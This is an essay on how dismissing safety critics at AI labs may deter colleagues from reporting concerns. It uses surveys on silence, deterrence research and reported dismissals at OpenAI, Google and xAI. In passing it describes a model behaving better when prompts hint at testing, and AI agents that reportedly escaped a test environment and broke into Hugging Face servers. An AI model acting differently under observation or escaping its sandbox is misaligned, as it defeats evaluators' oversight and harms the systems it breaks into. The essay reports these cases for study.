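# How punishing one dissenter can silence the rest of an AI safety team

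## What voice, silence and retaliation mean in an AI lab

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, employ safety researchers to look for ways those systems could do harm. These researchers test models before release, study how the models behave in unusual conditions and investigate incidents. Their findings are useful only if they reach someone with the power to act, which depends partly on what the researchers think will happen to them if they speak up. A lab that dismisses, demotes or sidelines a safety critic (an employee known to colleagues for raising safety concerns) may change what the rest of the team expects. If fear of sanction then reduces legitimate reporting or open disagreement, the reduction is usually called a chilling effect.

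Suppose a researcher is testing a model that her lab plans to release in nine days. In 6 of 200 runs, the model behaves noticeably better when the prompt contains hints that it is being tested. Six runs are not many, and a fault in her test software could explain them. Her manager has already told the executives that testing went well. Last spring a colleague on her team objected to a release, and a month later the lab moved him to a project nobody wanted, though she never learned why. She has until Friday to decide whether to write up the result.

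An employee who notices a worrying pattern exercises voice if she tells her manager or anyone else with power to act. She is silent if she knowingly withholds the concern. If she never noticed the pattern, she does not count as silent, however much harm followed, because she had nothing to withhold. Managers, hotlines and board committees are internal channels, while regulators, outside evaluators and journalists are external ones.

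Her colleague's transfer was a sanction, which is any disadvantage an employer imposes on an employee, from exclusion and demotion to dismissal, whatever the reason. It was retaliation only if the lab moved him because he had objected. Colleagues often cannot tell why someone was sanctioned, and a sanction can frighten them whether or not the person deserved it. Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers said the company had put corporate interests before safety.

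Specific deterrence is the effect of a punishment on the person punished. The transferred colleague, for example, may keep his next objection to himself. General deterrence is the effect on other people who learn of the punishment, such as the researcher with her six odd runs. When a lab dismisses someone, that person can no longer object inside the company, so any deterrence that remains there is general.

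Fear could keep her quiet, but so could the belief that the release will go ahead whatever she writes. This belief, called futility, silences even people who are not afraid. Psychological safety, a term from research on teams, is the belief that a person can admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished. Voice climate is a wider term for a team's shared belief about whether speaking up is both safe and worthwhile. A team in which everybody argues freely but nothing ever changes as a result has psychological safety but a poor voice climate.

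### Why labs depend on their staff

Employees see a test result the day it comes in, while outsiders mostly see the released model and whatever the lab chooses to publish about it. A model still in testing has no customers who could complain. Release pressure is even harder to detect from outside. An inspector can read a test report a year later, but it may take someone who was in the meeting to say that testing planned for three weeks lasted only one.

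Outside investigators also need help from insiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Chan reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, said talking to METR was part of his job.

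Corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* cites a study in which employees brought to light 18.3 percent of the fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The share of problems that only staff can reveal is plausibly larger in an AI lab. Fraud leaves evidence in accounts that auditors, regulators and reporters can examine, but they have much less evidence to examine when a model is unreleased.

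Employees who report misconduct usually tell their direct supervisor first, so the person who hears the concern is very often the person who assigns their work. In a 2011 survey of US employees by the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, 56 percent of first reports went to the direct supervisor, 26 percent to higher management, 5 percent to hotlines and 3 percent to outsiders (*Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower*, 2012). Eighteen percent of those who reported misconduct went outside the company at some point, but most of them had tried reporting it internally first.

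### How common silence is before any punishment

The best-known interview study on the subject is *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), which drew on interviews of 25 to 45 minutes with 40 full-time employees, all of them part-time MBA students. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise with a superior an issue they considered important, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work. They often avoided ordinary subjects, such as the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35 percent), and ethics or fairness (20 percent). A man at a nonprofit described a habit that would be worrying in a lab: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

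The interviewers sorted the reasons people gave, and most people gave several.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Getting a name as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

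Punishment by the employer ranks fourth among the reasons for staying silent. The two most common reasons are worries about standing among colleagues, and these could remain even if a company banned every form of retaliation. Milliken and colleagues argue that someone with a bad label loses trust, then information and cooperation, and eventually cannot do the job well. Interviewees also described learning to stay silent by watching others. One knew that a co-worker had already raised the matter with the boss and been brushed off, so decided to say nothing. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that others knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

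Forty business students are a small, unrepresentative sample, and "at least once" is an easy threshold to meet. The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of reasons people have than of how common each one is.

Two of the three interviewers, Morrison and Milliken, had already proposed an explanation for silence on this scale in *Organizational silence* (2000). They used the term for widespread withholding of information about problems, and treated it as a property of the organisation rather than of timid individuals. In their account, managers dislike negative feedback, particularly from below, and some hold unspoken beliefs that make it easy to ignore: that employees look after their own interests, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers centralise decisions and seldom ask for criticism. Employees compare notes and come to share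 the view that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

That shared view can be wrong. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their argument, Morrison and Milliken imagine an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and many people come to believe that the company punishes critics, though nobody has checked. Managers can be just as mistaken. They may take silence for consensus, because a release meeting without objections looks the same whether or not people have worries they aren't mentioning.

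This theory draws on earlier research, and the promotion story is an illustration, not a finding. Later work supports one part of the theory, the link with rank. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan that tied silence to a sense of powerlessness. The 2011 US survey is also consistent with the link, since 80 percent of managers who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 54 percent of other employees who saw it.

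Large surveys estimate the reporting rate, meaning the share of observed problems that people report. In practice they measure the share of witnesses who report, because they ask witnesses whether they did. The longest American series began in 1994, and its 2011 results appear in the Ethics Resource Center's *2011 National Business Ethics Survey* (2012). The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), whose research arm is now the Ethics Resource Center, continues the series as the Global Business Ethics Survey. The newest US results, collected from August 2022 to January 2023, are in ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024). The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) summarises a separate international survey by a British body, which found a similar reporting rate.

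| Survey | Employees who answered | Saw or knew of misconduct | Witnesses who reported it | Reporters who perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | 4,683 | 45% | 65% | 22% |
| United States, 2022–23 | 2,845 | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| 16 countries, 2024 | 12,000 | 25% | 64% | 46% |

In a company of 100 people that matched the 2022–23 figures, 46 would have seen misconduct in the past year. About 29 of them would have reported it and 17 would have kept quiet. Around 14 of the 29 would say they had suffered for reporting it.

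The reporting rates are nearly identical partly by chance, since the US figure climbed to 75 percent in 2017 before falling back. The rate also depends heavily on the question. When the Ethics Resource Center asked people in 2011 whether they had reported whatever they regarded as misconduct, 65 percent said yes. When it listed specific acts and asked about each one they had seen, the rate was 52 percent. Many witnesses had not thought of the act as misconduct, so by the definition above they were unaware rather than silent. The polling company Gallup found a still lower rate, 40 percent of those who know of unethical behaviour (Wetherell and Pendell, *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*).

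The last column may not show a real doubling of retaliation since 2011, because the survey changed during that time. When the 2021 survey produced an even higher US figure, 79 percent, the first possible reason an ECI researcher gave was a difference in how the question was asked. ECI also counts mistreatment by colleagues. In 2022–23 the most common form was a cold shoulder from other employees, which is a sanction only if the employer is behind it. The figures record perceptions, so, as IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct on the rise* (2012) points out, they include people who missed a promotion they would not have received anyway. They also leave out people who never realise that a discreet employer has punished them.

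All these surveys are of the general workforce, and they mostly cover familiar misconduct such as bullying, lying or theft. The researcher with six odd runs has an uncertain technical worry rather than a rule violation to report, and that is easier to talk herself out of. Silence about worries like hers could well be more common than the table suggests, though lab staff whose job is to find problems may also be more willing than most people to mention them.

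### Fear as a stated reason

CFA Institute reports that in the 2011 survey, 46 percent of those who saw wrongdoing and did not report it named fear of retaliation as a reason. The Ethics Resource Center's own companion report attributes that figure to the 2005 survey. In the same table, 59 percent of non-reporters expected no corrective action, making futility a more common reason than fear. In the 2024 international survey, the two reasons tied at 34 percent each.

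Some witnesses who named fear as a reason for staying silent might have stayed silent without it. In 2005, 53 percent of witnesses reported and 47 percent did not. Those who stayed silent and named fear made up about 22 percent of all witnesses, so if all of them had reported in the absence of fear, the reporting rate would have been about 75 percent. But respondents could name several reasons, and the percentages make it possible that everyone who named fear also thought reporting was pointless. In that case, removing the fear might not have raised the reporting rate at all.

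People are also bad at predicting whether they would report wrongdoing. Nine in ten employees told Gallup in 2020 that they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it, more than twice the share who actually do. The same doubt applies to *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans in which 33 percent said that fear of negative consequences would stop them reporting. Its publisher, Outten & Golden, is a law firm with a whistleblower practice.

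Comparing employees who fear retaliation with those who don't comes somewhat closer to measuring the effect of fear. In 2011, 74 percent of witnesses who felt able to question management without fear of retaliation reported what they saw, compared with 51 percent of those who feared it. Other differences between the groups must explain some of that 23-point gap. Managers, for instance, report more and probably have less to fear.

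Comparing retaliation rates between groups can even mislead us about how retaliation affects reporting. In 2022–23, the employees ECI classed as "on the road", who work at client sites or other changing locations, perceived the most retaliation (74 percent of reporters) and also had the highest reporting rate (78 percent). ECI's explanation is that more reporting brings more retaliation. That may be right, and if so it can hide a deterrent effect of retaliation on reporting. In ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), employees did include knowing of someone else's punishment among their reasons for silence. This is general deterrence by the employees' own account, though again only as a stated reason.

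The chilling effect of a sanction is the silence that fear of a similar fate adds to this baseline. Suppose a safety team notices 25 problems a year and reports 16 of them. The lab dismisses a critic, and the next year the team again notices 25 problems but reports only 12. Thirteen problems went unreported, but nine would have gone unreported anyway, so the dismissal can account for at most four. Some of those four may have a cause other than fear. A colleague might conclude from the dismissal that the lab no longer wants to hear about problems, and stop reporting them because it seems futile. A promise of protection from retaliation would do little to get that colleague to report problems again.

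## What colleagues saw in the dismissals at OpenAI, Google and xAI

When a lab dismisses a safety critic, the rest of the team usually sees none of the evidence. They have to work out what might get them dismissed too from what managers tell them, press reports and the dismissed person's posts. The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at OpenAI are the easiest to follow from a colleague's position, because both sides published their accounts within about a week.

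### Three researchers at OpenAI, 2026

All three had made their views on safety known. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown. In September all three researchers posted on X in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's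 *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, reporting that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its information policies and found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Four days later, Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public still did not know exactly what the researchers had shared or with whom. Bloomberg had reported only that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

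The researchers said nothing publicly until 8 October, when each posted an account of the exit conversation on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Korbak says he was told the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but that nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing.

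Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The reason Wang heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. The executive's emails arrived mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

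On the same day, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of an article in The Information about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models. They argued that the article had hurt them because they were trying to get AI companies to agree limits on such designs. They also objected to rumours inside the company about a shared board-level memo, and said nobody had ever put the allegation to them. Balesni had discussed his work across companies with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

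Most of the letter is about the people still at OpenAI. The company had never handled an investigation like the one into Hugging Face, and the researchers described its internal policies as "being developed in real time". They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could lead to dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation, to keep its models monitorable and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

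OpenAI had already answered some of this in a memo to staff on 7 October. In it, a research leader whom the company did not name praised the three, strongly agreed with their recommendations and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with speaking out, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI repeated the denial in a public statement on 9 October. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

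The most specific allegation came later in the month, in a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. According to the report, the investigation began after The Information's article of 1 September. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that some of them had been sending an outside researcher self-deleting messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

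### How strong is OpenAI's case?

A lab has good reasons to guard its model designs, which a rival or a hostile government could copy. OpenAI had a particular reason to worry because weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with METR, an outside evaluation group. If so, people arguing about METR may be overlooking the conduct that mattered most. Sending model designs to an outsider in self-deleting messages would be very different from answering METR's questions.

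OpenAI's critics also need to explain why it would have picked these three. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, so a company that wanted to get rid of people who spoke out on safety had hundreds to choose from. The researchers' defenders could reply that dismissing a few prominent people might be enough to frighten the rest. But the same could be said of almost any dismissal of a prominent critic, including a deserved one.

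The weak point in OpenAI's case is that outsiders can check little of it. According to Bot Mutiny, the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. Bot Mutiny reported no known outside review of either account as of 11 October. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, since describing a leak can repeat it and accusing named people in detail risks a lawsuit. The disappearing messages do not settle much either. Using them looks suspicious in a leak inquiry, but many people do so out of ordinary caution, and the deleted contents cannot show whether anyone leaked.

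OpenAI says its policies were clear, and the researchers say the company was still writing them. Both could be right, because a lab can have a clear rule against sharing model designs but no settled rule about how much an employee may tell an evaluator during an emergency. The three researchers' defence is mostly about the evaluator, while the allegation about Signal is about the designs.

The dismissals could frighten safety staff even if OpenAI did not intend to punish critics. An investigator looking for the source of a leak will naturally start with employees who knew the secret and had contacts outside the company. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators fit that description better than almost anyone else at OpenAI. Even an honest investigator would therefore suspect them more often, which gives colleagues in similar jobs some reason to feel exposed.

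### The cases colleagues already knew

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. Staff at AI labs tend to know the earlier cases, which go back to 2020, and may interpret a new dismissal in light of them.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked for an explanation, listed her conditions for staying, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to a group of colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the bar for publication.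 A week later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff and acknowledged that her departure had made some of them question their place at Google.

Mitchell openly criticised how Gebru had been treated and reportedly used software to search her own messages for evidence of it. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. Google said a review had found that she broke its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. The team had lost both its leaders within three months.

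OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Information first reported the dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Ilya Sutskever was then the company's chief scientist). According to Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and he believed this had counted against him. OpenAI said raising those concerns did not lead to his departure. His case closely resembles Balesni's because each man says he shared harmless material with people outside the company, and OpenAI suspected each of leaking.

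A month after the news about Aschenbrenner, employees learned about OpenAI's exit agreements from Kelsey Piper's reporting in Vox (collected in Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024*). Departing staff had to promise never to disparage OpenAI, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been there. The company then released former employees from the promise.

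The exit terms applied to everyone who left, critics or not, so they were not retaliation. But they kept information from the people who stayed. A colleague who wonders why someone left can normally ask. A person who has signed a promise not to criticise the company will answer evasively, and if the promise is itself secret, the colleague won't know the reason for the evasiveness.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI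 said it agreed that debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. This is modest evidence of fear, since people who felt safe would have had less reason to hide their names.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who led its product policy team and had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

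Devin Kim's dispute with xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went to court in June 2026. A legal complaint usually gives colleagues much more detail about dates, meetings and messages than a press statement does. But it contains only one side's allegations, and the employer normally files its formal answer weeks or months later. Until then, colleagues who read the complaint know the plaintiff's version far better than the company's, and no judge has assessed either.

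### What differed between the cases

Nearly all these people lost their jobs, so the cases hardly differ in severity. They differ more in how quickly the employer acted, what reason it gave and how close the alleged offence was to ordinary safety work. For the three OpenAI researchers, the table lists the reason each says the company gave in private, because its public reason was the same for all of them.

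| Case | What colleagues could see | Reason given | Distance from ordinary safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Gone at once, in the middle of a dispute over a paper | An email to colleagues, treated along with her conditions as a resignation | Small: she was contesting a decision about risk research |
| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Locked out for about a month, then dismissed | Moving confidential files and private data | Fairly large |
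| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Dismissed, with press reports of a leak | Leaking | Small, if he shared only a brainstorming document |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed after opposing a product | Sex discrimination | Very large |
| Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | A guard walked him out | How he communicated with METR | None that he could see: METR was his job |
| Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed in the same week | Speaking too much to safety organisations | Small |
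| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed in the same week | Opening an executive's email | Fairly large |

A colleague who took each reason at face value would draw different lessons from them. She would learn from Wang's to be careful with shared inboxes, but she would learn nothing about safety work from Beiermeister's. Korbak's would worry anyone who talks to an evaluator. But OpenAI announced the departures of Korbak, Balesni and Wang together and gave one general reason for them. Someone who knew only the public statement could not tell that one of the three had been given a reason unrelated to outside safety groups.

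Dismissals can also look more sudden than they are. The researchers called theirs abrupt, and they must have looked that way to a colleague who saw Korbak leave with a guard. But if the report about the phones is right, the inquiry had been under way for weeks. A long investigation suggests more care than a sudden decision, but it reassures colleagues only if they know about it. Here, they learned at the same time that investigators had asked to look at personal phones, which is not reassuring to anyone who has messaged a friend at METR.

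### Why an unclear reason can deter more

The researcher with the six odd test runs might see her lab dismiss a colleague for "mishandling information". That phrase could also cover five things she does in an ordinary month. She sends redacted results to an outside evaluator, asks a friend at another lab whether his test software has the same fault, describes a test to a board member, uses a shared inbox and keeps notes on her own laptop.

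If the lab says it dismissed her colleague for keeping notes on his own laptop, she stops doing that and carries on with the other four habits. If it says he sold model designs to a competitor, she changes nothing. If it gives no reason, he could have been dismissed for any of the five, and she may well give up all of them, because each habit only saves her perhaps an hour or slightly improves a test, while a wrong guess could lose her the job. She would then stop asking the evaluator and the friend, her best ways of finding out whether the six runs meant anything.

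In this way, punishing one act can discourage others that nobody meant to forbid. The researchers made the same point when they complained about having to guess where the line is, as did Wang in warning former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why". This remains an argument rather than a measured effect, since none of these cases shows how many harmless conversations stopped.

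Colleagues who trust their managers may not be frightened by a vague reason for a dismissal. They may assume that the person did something dreadful that they themselves would never do, and carry on as before. A clear reason can be worse than a vague one if it forbids something valuable. If a lab announced that it had dismissed someone for talking to METR, everyone there would understand why, and nobody would talk to METR. Clarity helps when the offence is narrow and well outside ordinary safety work.

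Colleagues must also believe the stated reason. Beiermeister was accused of sex discrimination, which is unrelated to safety research, so in principle the dismissal should not deter anyone from objecting to a product. But a colleague who thinks the charge was an excuse will still be frightened, and may conclude that a good record offers no protection because the company can always find a reason to dismiss someone.

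A lab can often make the rule clear without publishing the evidence against an individual. It could tell staff which kinds of material they may share with evaluators, who must approve an exception and whether the rules on private messaging apply to work done at METR's request. The researchers asked OpenAI for rules of this kind. If OpenAI had sent them out with the announcement on 1 October, colleagues would still have wondered what the three had done, but they would have had a better idea of what they could safely do the next day.

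### No lab has published figures from before and after

It is not known whether any of these dismissals reduced reporting, because no AI lab has published the affected teams' reporting rates from before and after. The best available evidence on OpenAI is the testimony of three people who had already left and had an obvious interest in how their dismissals looked. They may well have heard from frightened friends, but their letter appeared about a week after they left, much too early to show a lasting change. OpenAI's assurance that it welcomes concerns is no better evidence, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell management that they are afraid.

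Even good figures for autumn 2026 would be hard to interpret. In little more than three months OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, the petition and METR's investigation, and Altman publicly promised to give evaluators much greater access. In the week of the dismissals OpenAI also alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, and California's attorney general sent it an investigative subpoena, according to Nolan. Some of these events would have given employees more to report, and some would have made them more careful about what they wrote down. A fall in reports in October could have had several causes, and a steady number could hide a fall in the share of problems that employees reported.

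Departures also make it harder to tell whether fear is why a team reports fewer concerns. Fortune (2024) reported in August of that year that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement, estimated that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risk had left within a few months. If a team of 30 shrinks to 16, it will probably send fewer reports even if nobody who remains is afraid. The people who leave may also be the ones who used to object most.

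We also can't tell from these cases how often labs punish safety critics. We know about these people because they were prominent, talked to journalists or went to court. News reports don't cover the researcher whom a lab quietly moves to a dull project, like the colleague in the earlier example, or the one who objects to a release, loses the argument and is later promoted. A colleague deciding whether to speak up has the same incomplete information, though she may know of a few unreported cases among the people she works with.

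## How one punishment changes a colleague's estimate of the risk

A colleague who hears about a dismissal may never find out the reason for it, but she still has to decide what to do about her own next report. A simple inequality describes that decision. She reports if

p × B > q × C

Here p is the chance that her report fixes a problem that would otherwise remain, and B is the value she places on fixing it. q is the chance that the lab sanctions her for reporting, and C is how much the sanction would harm her.

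Suppose the researcher with the six odd test runs would pay $100,000 of her own money to have the problem fixed, and thinks reporting it has a 30 percent chance of getting it fixed. Reporting is then worth $30,000 to her. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 5 percent and its cost at $400,000, the expected cost is $20,000, so she reports. She would keep quiet if she thought the chance of dismissal was 7.5 percent or more.

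Few people do this calculation explicitly, and nobody knows the four numbers. But the inequality shows that a dismissal can silence her in more than one way. If it frightens her, q rises. If it convinces her that managers have stopped listening, p falls, and at 20 percent she would keep quiet because speaking up seemed futile, even if she were no more afraid than before.

### Many people share the benefit, but one person pays

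Suppose the flaw she suspects would cost each of a million users $50. Fixing it is worth $50 million to them, so a 30 percent chance of fixing it is worth $15 million. She values the fix at $100,000, which is generous because her own share is at most $50, but that is still only a five-hundredth of its value to all users. If her estimate of q rose from 5 to 8 percent, she would stay silent to avoid an expected loss of $32,000, and the users would lose a chance worth $15 million.

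Her $400,000 might consist of $250,000 in shares, $100,000 in lost salary and $50,000 for a damaged reputation. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Someone who loses her job normally forfeits any unvested shares. If the company triples in value after she joins, the shares she stands to lose do too, and C can grow even if the lab treats critics no differently.

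Dismissal can cost foreign staff much more. In the United States, a skilled worker on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. If the researcher held such a visa and added $150,000 because she might have to move her family abroad, C would be $550,000. She would then fall silent at an estimated risk of about 5.5 percent instead of 7.5.

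The harm from a bad reference is harder to estimate. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their safety researchers often know one another. A new employer may be wary of someone whose last employer accused her of mishandling information. But AI researchers are in demand, and a well-known critic may get offers from nonprofits or rival labs. For somebody with savings and a job offer, C may be quite small.

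### Certainty, speed and severity

Most research on deterrence is about crime. It usually assumes that an offender weighs benefits against drawbacks, much as the researcher does in the inequality. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 essay that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment itself, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013) reports that putting more police on the streets consistently deters crime, but that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. A review published by NSI (2024), an American research firm, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

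In the inequality, doubling q has the same effect as doubling C. But if people in labs respond to risk as offenders do, a rise in q should matter more than a proportional rise in C. A lab that often moves critics to dull projects might then deter more dissent than a lab that dismisses one critic every ten years.

I would not push this very far, though.

The evidence on severity comes mostly from adding years to sentences that were already long, which is a poor guide to the difference between keeping a job and losing it. "Certainty" also means something different in a lab. Unlike a burglar, who hopes not to be identified, a researcher who reports under her own name has identified herself, but she doesn't know how the lab will react. If she reports through an anonymous channel, q is the chance that the lab works out who wrote the report multiplied by the chance that it then sanctions her. If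 each is 20 percent, q is 4 percent. But anonymity will not protect her much if only three people saw the test results.

The speed of a punishment may matter because it affects how many colleagues connect the punishment to the dissent. If a lab dismisses someone the day after he objects to a release, nearly everyone will connect the two events, but fewer people will if the dismissal comes a year later.

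*Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence* (Stafford and Warr, 1993) defines specific deterrence by what people learn from their own experience and general deterrence by what they learn from other people's. The same person can learn from both, and escaping punishment counts as experience too, whether one's own or somebody else's. The researcher may have objected twice without any trouble and watched a dozen colleagues do the same. Her estimate of the risk should include those cases along with the transfer she remembers from last spring, although they are much easier to forget.

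### Experiments on watching someone else's punishment

*Effects of Vicarious Punishment* (Malouff, Thorsteinsson and colleagues, 2009) combined 21 samples, with 876 participants in total, to test whether people avoid a behaviour after seeing someone else punished for it. Those who had watched a punishment showed the behaviour less than those who had not, by 0.58 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average observer showed less of the behaviour than about 72 percent of the comparison group. The effect appeared in adults and children, with live and filmed examples, and with severe and mild punishments. However, the samples averaged only 42 people, and small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

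The best-known workplace experiment on this effect was published by Schnake in 1986. College students did a job alongside an actor who posed as another worker, and some of them saw him punished for low output. The students did not know beforehand that punishment was possible (Dickinson, Dutcher and Rodet, *Observed Punishment Spillover Effects*, 2015). Those who saw the punishment then produced more than those who saw the actor receive only a warning or nothing at all (Peterson, *The Effects of Punishment on Observers*, 2012). They had learned that the employer punished people at all. A new employee who had assumed that her lab welcomed dissent would learn much the same from the first dismissal of a dissenter.

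In a theoretical paper published in 1992, Linda Treviño proposed that a punishment affects observers in two ways. They learn what is likely to happen to them if they do the same thing, and they judge whether the punishment was fair, which affects their feelings about the employer and their later behaviour. *The Social Implications of Punishing Unethical Behavior* (1992), by Treviño and Ball, reports an experiment on both effects. Participants saw an employer respond to unethical conduct with no punishment, an appropriate one or a harsh one. Only the harsh punishment changed what they expected to happen to people who behaved that way. They also generally judged it the fairest and felt best about it.

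That seems to conflict with Malouff and colleagues' finding that mild punishments work too. Surprise may explain the difference. People who already expect an appropriate punishment learn little from seeing one, but they learn something new from a harsh one. If so, dismissing a critic would change colleagues' expectations most at a lab where nobody thought it could happen.

Dickinson and colleagues tried to separate learning about the risk from the other effects of watching. Participants played in groups of three, and each had ten tokens per round to keep or put into a group account. A token paid 2.5 cents to a player who kept it, or 1.25 cents to each of the three members if it went into the group account. Each player earned 25 cents if all three kept everything and 37.5 cents if all three gave everything. In some rounds, anyone who gave fewer than five tokens had a 50 percent chance of losing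 12.5 cents. The experimenters paired each participant with someone in a separate group and let some participants see whether that person had lost money.

After seeing someone else lose money, participants who could lose money themselves gave more, while those who were exempt gave less. Both effects appeared only among people with no previous experience of the punishment rule, and both faded over the rounds. The instructions stated the chance and size of the penalty, so participants changed their behaviour without learning anything new about either. A colleague might therefore become more cautious after a dismissal even if her estimate of q stayed the same. The results for exempt players also suggest that people who feel safe, such as a founder or an engineer whom every rival wants to hire, may not respond the way their more exposed colleagues do.

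### How far one case moves an estimate

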